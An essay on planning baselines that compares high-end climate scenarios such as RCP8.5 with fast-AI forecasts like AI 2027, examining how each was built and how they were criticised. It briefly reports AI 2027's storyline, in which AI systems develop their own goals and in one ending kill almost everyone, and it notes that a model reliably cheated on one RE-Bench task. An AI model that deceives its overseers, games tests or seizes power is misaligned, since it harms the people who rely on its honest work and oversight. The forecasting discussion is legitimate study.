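# Planning for fast AI progress when the fast scenario is judged unlikely

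## What a planning baseline is and why unlikely ones are disputed

A planning baseline is the scenario an organisation uses to write a plan and judge whether it is good enough. Most planners choose something close to what they expect to happen. Some choose a case they think unlikely, because a bad plan would do the most damage in that case. Climate researchers have argued about this practice for most of a decade. A similar argument, about how fast AI will progress, is now under way in AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

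Suppose a safety team of twenty people at an AI company thinks there is a one in ten chance of very fast progress, in which AI systems will, within two years, do almost all of the company's research and improve their own successors faster than people can follow. In that case, the team has two years to prepare its testing, security and monitoring. Otherwise it has longer, perhaps decades. Some of its best ideas are research projects that need five years to produce results. If the team plans for the fast case, most of its members will work on measures that can be effective within two years, and several of the long projects will never start. If it plans for the more likely case, the long projects will start, but there is a one in ten chance that the fast systems will arrive before any of them is finished. The team can't choose between these plans based on the probability alone, because the choice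 also depends on what it wants a baseline for.

### Scenario, forecast and baseline

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario in the glossary of its *Annex I* (2022) as "a plausible description of how the future may develop", based on a consistent set of assumptions about factors such as prices and the rate of technological change. It also describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario in this sense is a claim about what follows if its assumptions hold, so showing that they are unlikely does not refute it. The definition's weakness is that it attaches no probability to "plausible", so two people can agree that a scenario is plausible while one means a one-in-five chance and the other means one in a thousand.

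A forecast gives the probability that something will happen, such as "There is a 20% chance that AI fully automates coding by the end of 2028." Anyone can check a forecaster's record by collecting many forecasts and seeing whether about a fifth of the 20% ones came true.

A scenario becomes a planning baseline when people base their plans on it, whatever its text says. Its use can change while the text stays the same, and much of the trouble described below began that way.

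### Four uses of the word "baseline"

Often the baseline is the course the planner expects events to take. A finance department, for example, sets next year's budget on it. Climate researchers called this "business as usual", which the IPCC glossary explains as no policies beyond those in place and development in line with recent trends. A baseline used this way is judged by how likely it is, so an unlikely one is a mistake.

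Policy analysts more often use "baseline" to mean a no-policy reference, which they need in order to say how much good a measure does. The IPCC (2014) described its baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" and denied that they were predictions. Since governments usually do act, such a reference can be quite unlikely without being defective, as long as it is a fair picture of what would happen if they didn't. Some references leave out all policy against the problem, while others, called current-policy scenarios, keep whatever is already in force and are much closer to the expected course.

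A stress test is a case severe enough to show where a plan fails. Banks and insurers have used high-emission climate scenarios as stress tests, according to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026).

Finally, a baseline can be a design standard, the most severe conditions in which something has to work. An engineer may build a sea wall to hold back a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. She doesn't expect that flood next year, but a wall that couldn't hold it back would be too low.

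These uses differ in how much the scenario's likelihood matters. For example, a town might have a reservoir that lasts 120 days without rain. The longest dry spell is 60 days in a normal summer, but 150 days in about one summer in twenty. If the water manager announces 150 dry days as the expected course for next summer, he will be wrong nineteen times in twenty, and the town will ration water unnecessarily. If he uses the same 150 days as a stress test, he learns that the reservoir would run dry thirty days too soon, which is true whether the chance of such a drought is one in twenty or one in fifty. If the council then considers enlarging the reservoir to hold 150 days of water, it is treating the drought as a design standard, and its decision should depend on how likely the drought is and what the extra thirty days cost.

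Using the fast case as a stress test shows the safety team which safeguards would be missing in two years, while using it as a design standard requires the team to have those safeguards ready by then.

### A high-end climate scenario: RCP8.5

Climate models need a figure for future greenhouse gases to project future temperatures. During the 2010s, researchers commonly took it from four standard pathways, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which van Vuuren and colleagues (2011) describe as covering a wide range of the existing literature. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing measures how far greenhouse gases and other drivers have shifted the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times. In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technical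 progress and no climate policy. On those assumptions, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by the end of the century.

RCP8.5 was an extreme no-policy reference scenario. In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), the climate researchers Hausfather, Peters and Forster place it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time, and they write that it was never a likely outcome, even for a world that ignored climate change. Yet people frequently called it "business as usual", which Hausfather had complained about in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (2019), and that label made it sound like the expected course. Others treated it as the worst case, which is what the European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) calls it. Different readers therefore took the same scenario as a reference, an expected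 outcome or a stress test.

The mix-up inflates estimates of climate progress. A new medium scenario, roughly in line with current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Measured against RCP8.5, policy and cheaper clean energy appear to have prevented 1.7°C of warming. Hausfather and colleagues prefer to measure against the average of the published no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, which reduces the figure to 0.7°C. More than half of the apparent progress therefore comes from the choice of baseline. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the new set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), have since judged emissions as high as those of RCP8.5 implausible and dropped them.

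### A fast AI scenario: AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story of very fast AI progress, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the AI Futures Project to write it. In the story, AI agents get steadily better at programming through 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027, the systems of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, come close to automating coding, and China steals one of its trained models. The systems then take over AI research, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives about a year after automated coding. After signs appear that the systems have goals of their own, a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings from this point. In one, the race continues and the AIs kill almost everyone in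 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer method, and avoids catastrophe.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, told Daniel Filan (2026) in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he and his co-authors wanted a concrete story for others to disagree with and build on. He said the story also helps people who agree with it to set priorities. This second use makes AI 2027 a candidate for a planning baseline.

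Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027* for general readers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers take it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about 80% of what might happen. That figure is a rough probability, so a planner can use it more or less directly in a decision. The 90th percentile figure for RCP8.5 is a rank among published scenarios. It measures how many of those scenarios are lower, not the chance that the world will stay lower, so a planner would first need an estimate of that probability.

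### Mode, median and skew

People who forecast AI usually give an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. Summing up such a distribution in a single year is harder than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives an event these chances:

| Year | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
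| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 to 10 | 35% in all, no single year above 8% | 90% |
| Later | 10%, over several decades | 100% |

The mode, the most likely year, is year 2. The median, the point by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, falls in year 4. They differ because the distribution is skewed. The event can't happen earlier than now but could happen very late, so the probability is highest near the start and trails off over later years. As a result, the event will probably not have happened by the end of its most likely year.

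Neither number is a safe deadline for a team that has to be ready beforehand. Safeguards finished at the end of year 4 have a 55% chance of being too late, and those finished at the end of year 2 have a 30% chance. A team that accepts only a 10% chance of being late has to finish by the end of year 1, even though it thinks there is a 90% chance that it could have taken longer.

Kokotajlo's own distribution has this shape. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The distribution is for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

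In a footnote to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland state that the story depicts "something like our mode" and that their median is somewhat later. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* found the choice "a bit disingenuous" and would have set the story in 2029 or 2030. One of the co-authors answered that any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine so long as the writers are open about it. Another participant said that he might estimate six months for an ordinary project but get only four when he writes out the steps, because the list leaves out delays that are individually unexpected. A story told step by step tends to date events too early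 for the same reason.

The co-author's rule seems fair for a story meant to make people think, but it is too loose for an expected course, where a date at the 15th percentile would be badly wrong. Being open about the choice of date also proved difficult. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians and reported the difference as a change of mind, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but measuring from the 2027 in the title overstates the change by about a year.

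### What planners could do with the fast case

Some people would keep the fast case as the baseline even at modest odds because of its leverage, meaning the good that a given effort does if a particular scenario comes true. One commenter in the *Broad Timelines* discussion, who gives about a 25% chance to full automation of AI research within two and a half years, thinks most people in the field should work on early arrival. The commenter argues that fewer people have prepared for it, that the world will still resemble today's when the work has to succeed, and that the danger is greater. The commenter also expects such work to remain useful if progress is slow. MacAskill and Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), agree that both probability and leverage matter but think that longer timelines have advantages of their own. For leverage to justify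 a fast baseline for the team that gives the fast case a one-in-ten chance, effort aimed only at that case must do more than nine times as much good there as effort aimed only at the slower cases would do in them.

Others would use the fast case only as a stress test or a hedge, a share of effort that limits the loss if the case comes true without betting that it will. Climate research has done roughly this. Pielke (2026) notes in his newsletter *The Honest Broker* that the highest of the new emissions scenarios is exploratory, not a reference, and that the medium one is the benchmark for current policies. On AI, Ord urges governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival. He thinks AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against it and sees a risk that they are betting on it, though he isn't sure because the whole portfolio of their work is hard to know.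 Another commenter disagrees about the professionals, arguing that too much of their work is research that could not finish in time and too little of it tries to buy time.

In the Forethought essay, Ord proposes planning across the whole distribution. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Acting as if the 35% case were certain would mean giving up both the hedge against early arrival and the long projects that are useful only if AI comes late. A field with hundreds of people can spread its work over all four periods, but a team of twenty can do so only thinly. The team also loses the convenience of a baseline, which gives it one definite case to test a plan against.

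## How high-end scenarios are built in climate research and AI forecasting

RCP8.5 and AI 2027 are both near the top of their ranges, but their makers worked in opposite directions. For RCP8.5, climate researchers fixed a level of radiative forcing for 2100 and then looked for a scenario that reached it. For AI 2027, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors started from the present and asked what was most likely to happen in each successive period. A planner who adopts either scenario also has to consider the questions that its makers didn't need to ask.

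### Choosing the forcing level first

The four RCPs were designed mainly to supply inputs for a large round of climate model runs, in which research groups around the world carry out the same experiments and compare the results. The designers therefore wanted a few forcing levels spread across the range in the literature. The highest level came from the upper tenth percentile of the scenarios available in 2007, as Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*.

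The designers then needed a published scenario that reached 8.5 watts per square metre. They chose A2r, published in 2007 by a group at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. A2r was a revision of a scenario in an IPCC set from 2000. To turn A2r into RCP8.5, Riahi and colleagues recalibrated it to 2005 data, revised the near-term energy trends, especially for developing countries, and added maps of land use and air pollution. They kept most of the assumptions about population, income and technology. The story behind RCP8.5 was about 26 years old in 2026, when van Vuuren and colleagues dropped emissions that high from their scenarios.

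The selection worked backwards, but the institute's models calculate forwards from assumptions to emissions. The modellers enter population, income and technology costs, and an energy model called MESSAGE works out the cheapest way to meet the resulting energy demand in eleven world regions up to 2100. Companion models cover farming and forests. The emissions follow from the fuels, crops and livestock in the results.

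Riahi and colleagues also built some scenarios backwards from a fixed end point. They started with RCP8.5, set lower limits on forcing and had the model find the cheapest way to stay within each one. The tightest limit, 2.6 watts per square metre, meant avoiding 87% of the century's CO2 emissions. Earlier studies that started from A2r had suggested this might be technically impossible, but they had kept gains in energy efficiency close to the original storyline. When the modellers let efficiency improve about twice as fast, the target became feasible. Modellers working towards a fixed end point can often reach it by loosening an assumption, so the value of the result depends on whether the looser assumption is realistic.

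### The inputs to RCP8.5

These are the main figures that Riahi and colleagues give for RCP8.5:

| Quantity | RCP8.5 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2100 | 12 billion | Near the high end of the literature |
| World GDP in 2100, in 2005 dollars | About $250 trillion | Middle of the literature |
| Income per head in 2100 | About $20,000 | Well below the literature's median |
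| Yearly fall in energy used per unit of GDP | 0.5% | About 1% between 1940 and 2000 |
| Primary energy demand over the century | Almost triples | |
| Coal use by 2100 | Almost ten times as high | |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in 2100 | About 120 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Three times the level in 2000 |
| CO2 emissions over the whole century | About 7,300 billion tonnes | |

The assumption of slow efficiency gains looks small but has a large effect over a century. If efficiency improves by 0.5% a year, a dollar of output in 2100 takes about 61% of the energy it took in 2000. At the historical rate of 1%, it would take about 37%. With population and income unchanged, the slower rate therefore raises energy demand in 2100 by about two thirds.

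Coal meets much of that demand because Riahi and colleagues made the alternatives expensive in their scenario. Renewable technologies get less than 10% cheaper each time their installed capacity doubles worldwide. Easily extracted oil and gas become scarce, and their prices roughly double by the middle of the century. Countries trade little energy and depend on domestic supplies, which for many means coal. Some of that coal is made into liquid fuel. The tenfold rise in coal use seems to be measured from 2000. Hausfather and colleagues give a fivefold rise, presumably because they measure from a later year, when the world was already burning much more coal.

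RCP8.5 assumes that governments adopt no climate policy but respond to air pollution as they had in the past. Riahi and colleagues assumed that governments would carry out the air-quality laws they had already passed or planned, and that countries would tighten pollution controls once income per head passed $5,000. As a result, global sulphur dioxide emissions in the scenario fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030, while CO2 emissions keep rising.

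The coal assumption drew the most specific criticism. Hausfather and colleagues recount that Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. Riahi and colleagues had compared the unconventional oil and gas use they assumed with geological estimates. They found it was within the upper bounds of what might theoretically be extractable, but well beyond the reserves that companies could extract at the time. Such a check can show that an input is possible, but not that it is likely.

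### Another route to the same forcing: SSP5-8.5

For the next round of climate model runs, researchers kept the forcing level but changed the social and economic assumptions behind it. They had developed a new set of narratives, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), and they based the top scenario, SSP5-8.5, on the fifth. In this narrative, population peaks and then declines, incomes grow fast, and poorer regions catch up with richer ones. People live in ways that use a lot of energy and materials, and abundant fossil fuels supply the energy.

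RCP8.5 describes a crowded world that stays fairly poor and uses energy inefficiently, while SSP5-8.5 describes a less crowded and much richer one. Sarofim and colleagues take the pair as evidence that very different pathways can lead to the same forcing. The forcing is only nominally the same, though. In the standard scenario database, RCP8.5 reaches 8.4 watts per square metre in 2100 and SSP5-8.5 reaches 8.7. In one climate model the gap was wider, at 7.8 for RCP8.5 and 9.2 for SSP5-8.5.

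Climate models have mostly used greenhouse gas concentrations as input, so the people who run them haven't needed a scenario's assumptions about population and income. This makes high-end forcing hard to refute by attacking those assumptions. A demographer who shows that the population will never reach 12 billion has ruled out RCP8.5's account of the century, but SSP5-8.5 reaches the same forcing with fewer people. A critic of the forcing level gets further by testing the assumption both scenarios share, which is that people will burn an enormous amount of fossil fuel. In SSP5-8.5, emissions reach 126 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2100.

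### How the AI 2027 authors wrote their story

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the main version of AI 2027 forward, without choosing an ending in advance. They described the near future, asked what would most plausibly come next, and repeated this until the story ended in disaster. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the other ending, in which OpenBrain slows down, was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. For that ending, they therefore worked partly backward from the outcome.

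A month-by-month story needs details that no forecaster could defend individually. For example, the US government finances OpenBrain through an unusual kind of defence contract, but the authors admit they aren't at all confident that this is the most likely arrangement. They picked something specific to make the story concrete.

They took more care over the quantities. OpenBrain's early network of data centres has the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, has cost $100 billion and draws 2 gigawatts. In 2027 the company uses 6% of its computing power to run about 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Numbers like these come from a separate forecast of computing power. Two more forecasts support the pace of the story. The timelines forecast estimates when AI will be able to take over coding, and the takeoff forecast estimates how quickly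 superintelligence follows.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) has the most detailed method and has drawn the most criticism. It estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". To meet that definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must also finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or AI companies.

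### Extending the time-horizon trend

One of the two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives a model an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, was at about that level.

Lifland and Jurkovic then had to estimate how fast the horizon was growing. According to METR, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every three and a half months since the start of 2024. They settled on a doubling time of four and a half months, between the longer trend, which rested on more data, and the more recent one.

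The target was harder to set. Jurkovic put it at tasks that take a person a month and a half. Lifland thought an AI would need to complete six-month tasks in real work, but raised the figure to ten years on METR's tests to allow for the difference between test tasks and real ones. His 80% interval for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Whether the doubling time stays constant also matters. Each forecaster gave a 10% chance that it would lengthen. Lifland split the rest evenly between a constant doubling time and one that shrinks by 10% with every doubling, while Jurkovic leaned slightly towards the constant one. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. The central estimates give the following results, counting 2,000 working hours to a year and starting in March 2025:

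| | Jurkovic's target: 1.5 months | Lifland's target: 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | About 10 | About 16 |
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | 45 months, to December 2028 | 73 months, to April 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 29 months, to August 2027 | 37 months, to April 2028 |

The forecast date for Lifland's target shifts by three years depending on the shape of the curve. The forecasters took the shrinking doubling time seriously for two reasons. The recent trend was faster than the old one, and people seem to need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. They admit that the second reason may not apply to AI.

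They then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. A simulation repeatedly drew values for most of the inputs from their whole range. The median was 2027 for both forecasters, earlier than most of the dates in the table, largely because they also expected AI to speed up its own development. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project responds to accusations that it relies too heavily on straight lines on graphs by saying that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start. That seems fair, although this forecast's early dates depend heavily on departures from the line.

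### Benchmarks and gaps

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR has compared AI agents with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far and estimated that AI would reach a score of 1.5, higher than about 95% of the human attempts, in 2026.

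An AI that does well on short, self-contained tasks still can't replace the engineers at an AI company. The forecasters therefore listed the differences between the benchmark and the real job and estimated how long it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for their own estimates. The medians, in months, were:

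| Gap between the benchmark and the job | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills of frontier AI work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
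| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The forecasters disagreed most about working without ready-made feedback. On RE-Bench, a program scores every attempt, but an engineer often gets a vague description of what someone wants and has to work out whether the result is good. This method gave a median date for the superhuman coder of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

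One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that this approach has a poor record, because people misjudge which abilities a job needs and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that solving earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen far short of what superhuman coding requires, although people had admittedly once thought chess would take general intelligence. The forecasters allowed for unknown gaps in the table's last row, but Lifland's allowance is only about an eighth of his total. If the objection is right about the history, that allowance is the one to increase.

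### AI that speeds up AI research

Both methods first estimate how many months of progress, at roughly the 2024 pace, remain before the superhuman coder. The forecasters then convert this into calendar time. If 40 such months remain and AI doubles the pace of progress throughout, the superhuman coder arrives in 20 months. Faster research can also produce better AI systems, which speed up research further, and without this feedback the AI 2027 scenario would unfold much more slowly.

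The gains are smaller than the productivity of individual researchers would suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic give the example of AI agents that make researchers 50% more productive. Researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, so better algorithms might arrive only about 15% faster. Algorithms account for roughly half of AI progress, and larger amounts of computing power account for the rest, which would bring the overall gain to 7% or 8%. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason similarly in the story itself, where a fourfold speed-up in algorithms becomes a roughly twofold speed-up overall. (Simple averaging would give two and a half.)

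The forecasters also had to guess how the speed-up grows on the way to the superhuman coder. Suppose today's AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1, and a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to apply steady exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which would make it 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code applied the growth to the whole multiplier, which gives 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06. In a note from December 2025, they estimate that this mistake moved the median date by about nine months.

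### Criticism of the timeline models

A computational physicist who went through the code in mid-2025 published a long critique, most of it about the shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then all the doublings together, even infinitely many, take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Written as a formula, with t in months, the horizon is

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58

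This becomes infinite at t = 45 for any starting horizon. By December 2028, when the curve with a constant doubling time has just reached Jurkovic's target, the other curve has passed every finite target.

Someone else tested this by cutting the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because many of the simulated futures used a constant or lengthening doubling time, so the extra doublings delayed the superhuman coder in those futures.

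An infinite value doesn't by itself invalidate the curve, because the forecasters needed it only as far as their target and, as the critic acknowledged, many useful approximations break down outside their range. The stronger complaint was that the April version fixed the 10% figure with no range around it and very little argument for it, even though few other numbers mattered as much. The critic also thought the recent speed-up might be a one-off gain from new training methods. Even if it lasted, it would be weak evidence for this particular curve, since many other curves also grow faster than exponentially.

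One of the forecasters' arguments turned out to support the opposite conclusion. They thought progress was speeding up because companies used to hold finished models back for longer. But if an early model was ready well before its release, developers took longer to get from that model to the current ones, so progress was slower than it appears from the release dates.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication. He accepted several points, agreed to remove the argument about release delays, and used a range for the 10% figure in his revised model. He still disagreed with the critic about method. With the revised inputs, his median moved from 2027 to 2029 under the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They said this was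 unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

The disclaimer seems right to me in substance, and it changes how a planner should read the dates.

They are the judgements of well-informed people, run through a simulation that keeps the arithmetic consistent. The critique weakens the claim that METR's data point to 2027, but it leaves open whether 2027 was a reasonable guess.

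### The AI Futures Model

On the last day of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It still uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding. The main change is to the feedback loop. The old forecast drew a smooth curve between today's speed-up and the one expected from a superhuman coder. The new model calculates the speed of research from coding work, computing power for experiments, and research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Even if AI makes coding almost effortless, researchers still have to wait for experiments. Each further improvement in software also takes more effort than the last.

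These limits slow progress most in the years before AI fully automates coding, when the old forecast already included large speed-ups. The new model's date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's, and the AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference to these smaller early speed-ups. Kokotajlo's median moved less, because he and his colleagues treat a model's output as one piece of evidence among several.

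The Project has kept revising the model. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each forecaster weighs three ways of estimating when coding becomes fully automated. The revised model also accounts for the fact that a company has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The update's forecasts hold only if developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they resemble a no-policy reference, like RCP8.5, more than an expected course. A planner who expects governments or companies to slow development has to add that delay separately.

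### Five AI futures instead of one

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, to give policymakers a varied set of futures to test policies against. They modelled the set partly on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), so climate research directly influenced at least one set of AI scenarios.

The team began with 25 factors that could change an important decision and cut these to nine that were as independent as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole of AI research at least three times as fast, or whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After several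 rounds of comments from experts, it published five scenarios with two endings each.

The Centre for Future Generations says it dropped an arms race without automated AI research from its scenarios because it judged this unrealistic. It also dropped futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse. It didn't consider these unlikely, but it thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy. The number of scenarios of a given kind therefore doesn't indicate how likely that kind is, and the Centre chose not to assign likelihoods.

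The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents scenarios for different rates of AI progress. In Plateau, the slowest, developers run out of good training data, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, and investors lose interest. In Take-off, the fastest, AI agents triple the pace of research at the two leading companies during 2027, research there is almost fully automated by the summer of 2028, and superintelligent agents are on sale by early 2029. This timeline is roughly a year behind the one in *AI 2027*. Slow progress isn't necessarily safe, since Plateau can end with either cheap, useful AI tools or a wave of cyberattacks.

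The resemblance between Take-off and AI 2027 is weak evidence for either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on the Centre's drafts, and the Centre used AI 2027's forecast of computing power as an upper bound for its own. The Centre's scenarios also start from fairly similar assumptions about computing power. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, compared with 3.4-fold in AI 2027, and growth then slows most in Plateau.

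The Centre declines to give likelihoods, but it states in its summary that futures without disruption are unlikely and that there is no business-as-usual scenario. The method can't support this judgement about probability, because the team selected the futures for their relevance.

The British government's science office, GO-Science, did something similar. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, which updates a set from 2023, combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios. These leave out any policy response so that officials can add a policy and see what it would change.

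### What each method leaves unexamined

When a scenario is chosen because it reaches a set end point, such as 8.5 watts per square metre for RCP8.5, its builders have little need to ask how likely the route is. Each of RCP8.5's inputs could be defended from the literature, but a planner also needs to know how likely they are to occur together. Suppose a large population, slow gains in efficiency, expensive renewables and plentiful coal each had a one-in-four chance. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 256. The true figure would be higher because they aren't independent. A poor world with little trade, for example, would probably also innovate slowly.

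A fixed end date can also hide what happens after it. Sarofim and colleagues find that the world is considerably more likely to pass 8.5 watts per square metre of radiative forcing by 2150 than by 2100, so a scenario that is wrong about this century can still be useful for the next.

Building forwards has the great advantage of making the author examine every step, but it can make the whole story seem more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening on time, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%, even though no single step looks doubtful. People also underestimate how long a project will take because they picture the steps going as planned, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. The forum participant whose step-by-step estimate came to four months instead of six was describing this error.

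Uneven delays make it worse, because a step can finish only a few months early but can run years late. Lifland's median for making AI coders cheap and fast enough was 6.9 months, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months. With the kind of distribution he used, the average is about 22 months, three times the median. A writer who gives every step in a story its typical length will therefore usually have it finish too soon. The simulations avoid this particular mistake because they sometimes draw the long delays.

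Simulations can't include a delay that nobody put in the model. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year to their model's result because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might prioritize something other than building a superhuman coder. In April 2025, Lifland added two years for factors outside the models, and Jurkovic added one. These corrections are rough, but they lengthen the forecasts, as the planning fallacy would suggest. A list of steps can also miss a lucky breakthrough, so a forward-built scenario isn't necessarily too fast.

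AI forecasting has no equivalent of radiative forcing, a physical quantity that climate models can use without knowing which society produced it. Two AI systems with the same time horizon could differ greatly in what they can do outside coding and in how dangerous they are, so an AI scenario can't be reduced to a single number for 2027 or 2030.

A planner can still work backwards through part of a fast AI scenario to find the pace of progress it requires. For a superhuman coder to arrive by the end of 2027, the time horizon had to reach its target within 33 months of March 2025. It would have to double every 3.3 months on average to reach Jurkovic's target, slightly faster than the pace METR had measured since 2024, and every two months to reach Lifland's. The safety team of twenty could do the same with its own two-year case, then watch for the pace of progress that case depends on.

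## Estimating how likely a high-end scenario is

The safety team of twenty gave its two-year case a one in ten chance. It can't estimate that probability by counting published scenarios or by asking whether a story like AI 2027 will come true. Climate researchers have calculated the chance of exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre using models simple enough to run millions of times. AI forecasters rely much more on judgement, and in November 2026 some of the best known moved their dates forward by a year or more within a week of reading one report.

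### Percentiles of published scenarios

A tenth of the scenarios available in 2007 exceeded RCP8.5's forcing level. Sarofim and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the world had a 10% chance of exceeding it, because nobody designed those scenarios to be equally likely. Modellers may write a scenario to test a policy or explore an extreme, and one group may publish a dozen variants of the same assumptions.

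Suppose modellers have published 40 scenarios, and four of them, or 10%, exceed a certain level of emissions. If another group then publishes 40 variants of a world with cheap solar power, all below that level, the share falls to 5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the future. Treating such shares as probabilities would also give each of the Centre for Future Generations' five AI scenarios a 20% chance, and adding a sixth would lower the chance of Take-off to 17%.

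Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, accept that scenarios without probabilities are useful for many purposes, but worry about how readers fill in the missing probabilities. Some readers treat every scenario as equally likely.

### Stories and speed bands

Readers of AI 2027 can make the opposite mistake and give fast progress too little probability, because a story with so many steps will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. A safety team would face the same deadline even if China never stole a model and no committee voted on slowing down.

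*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls its story "one of many possible futures". Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that a vaguer story would have been more likely to be true.

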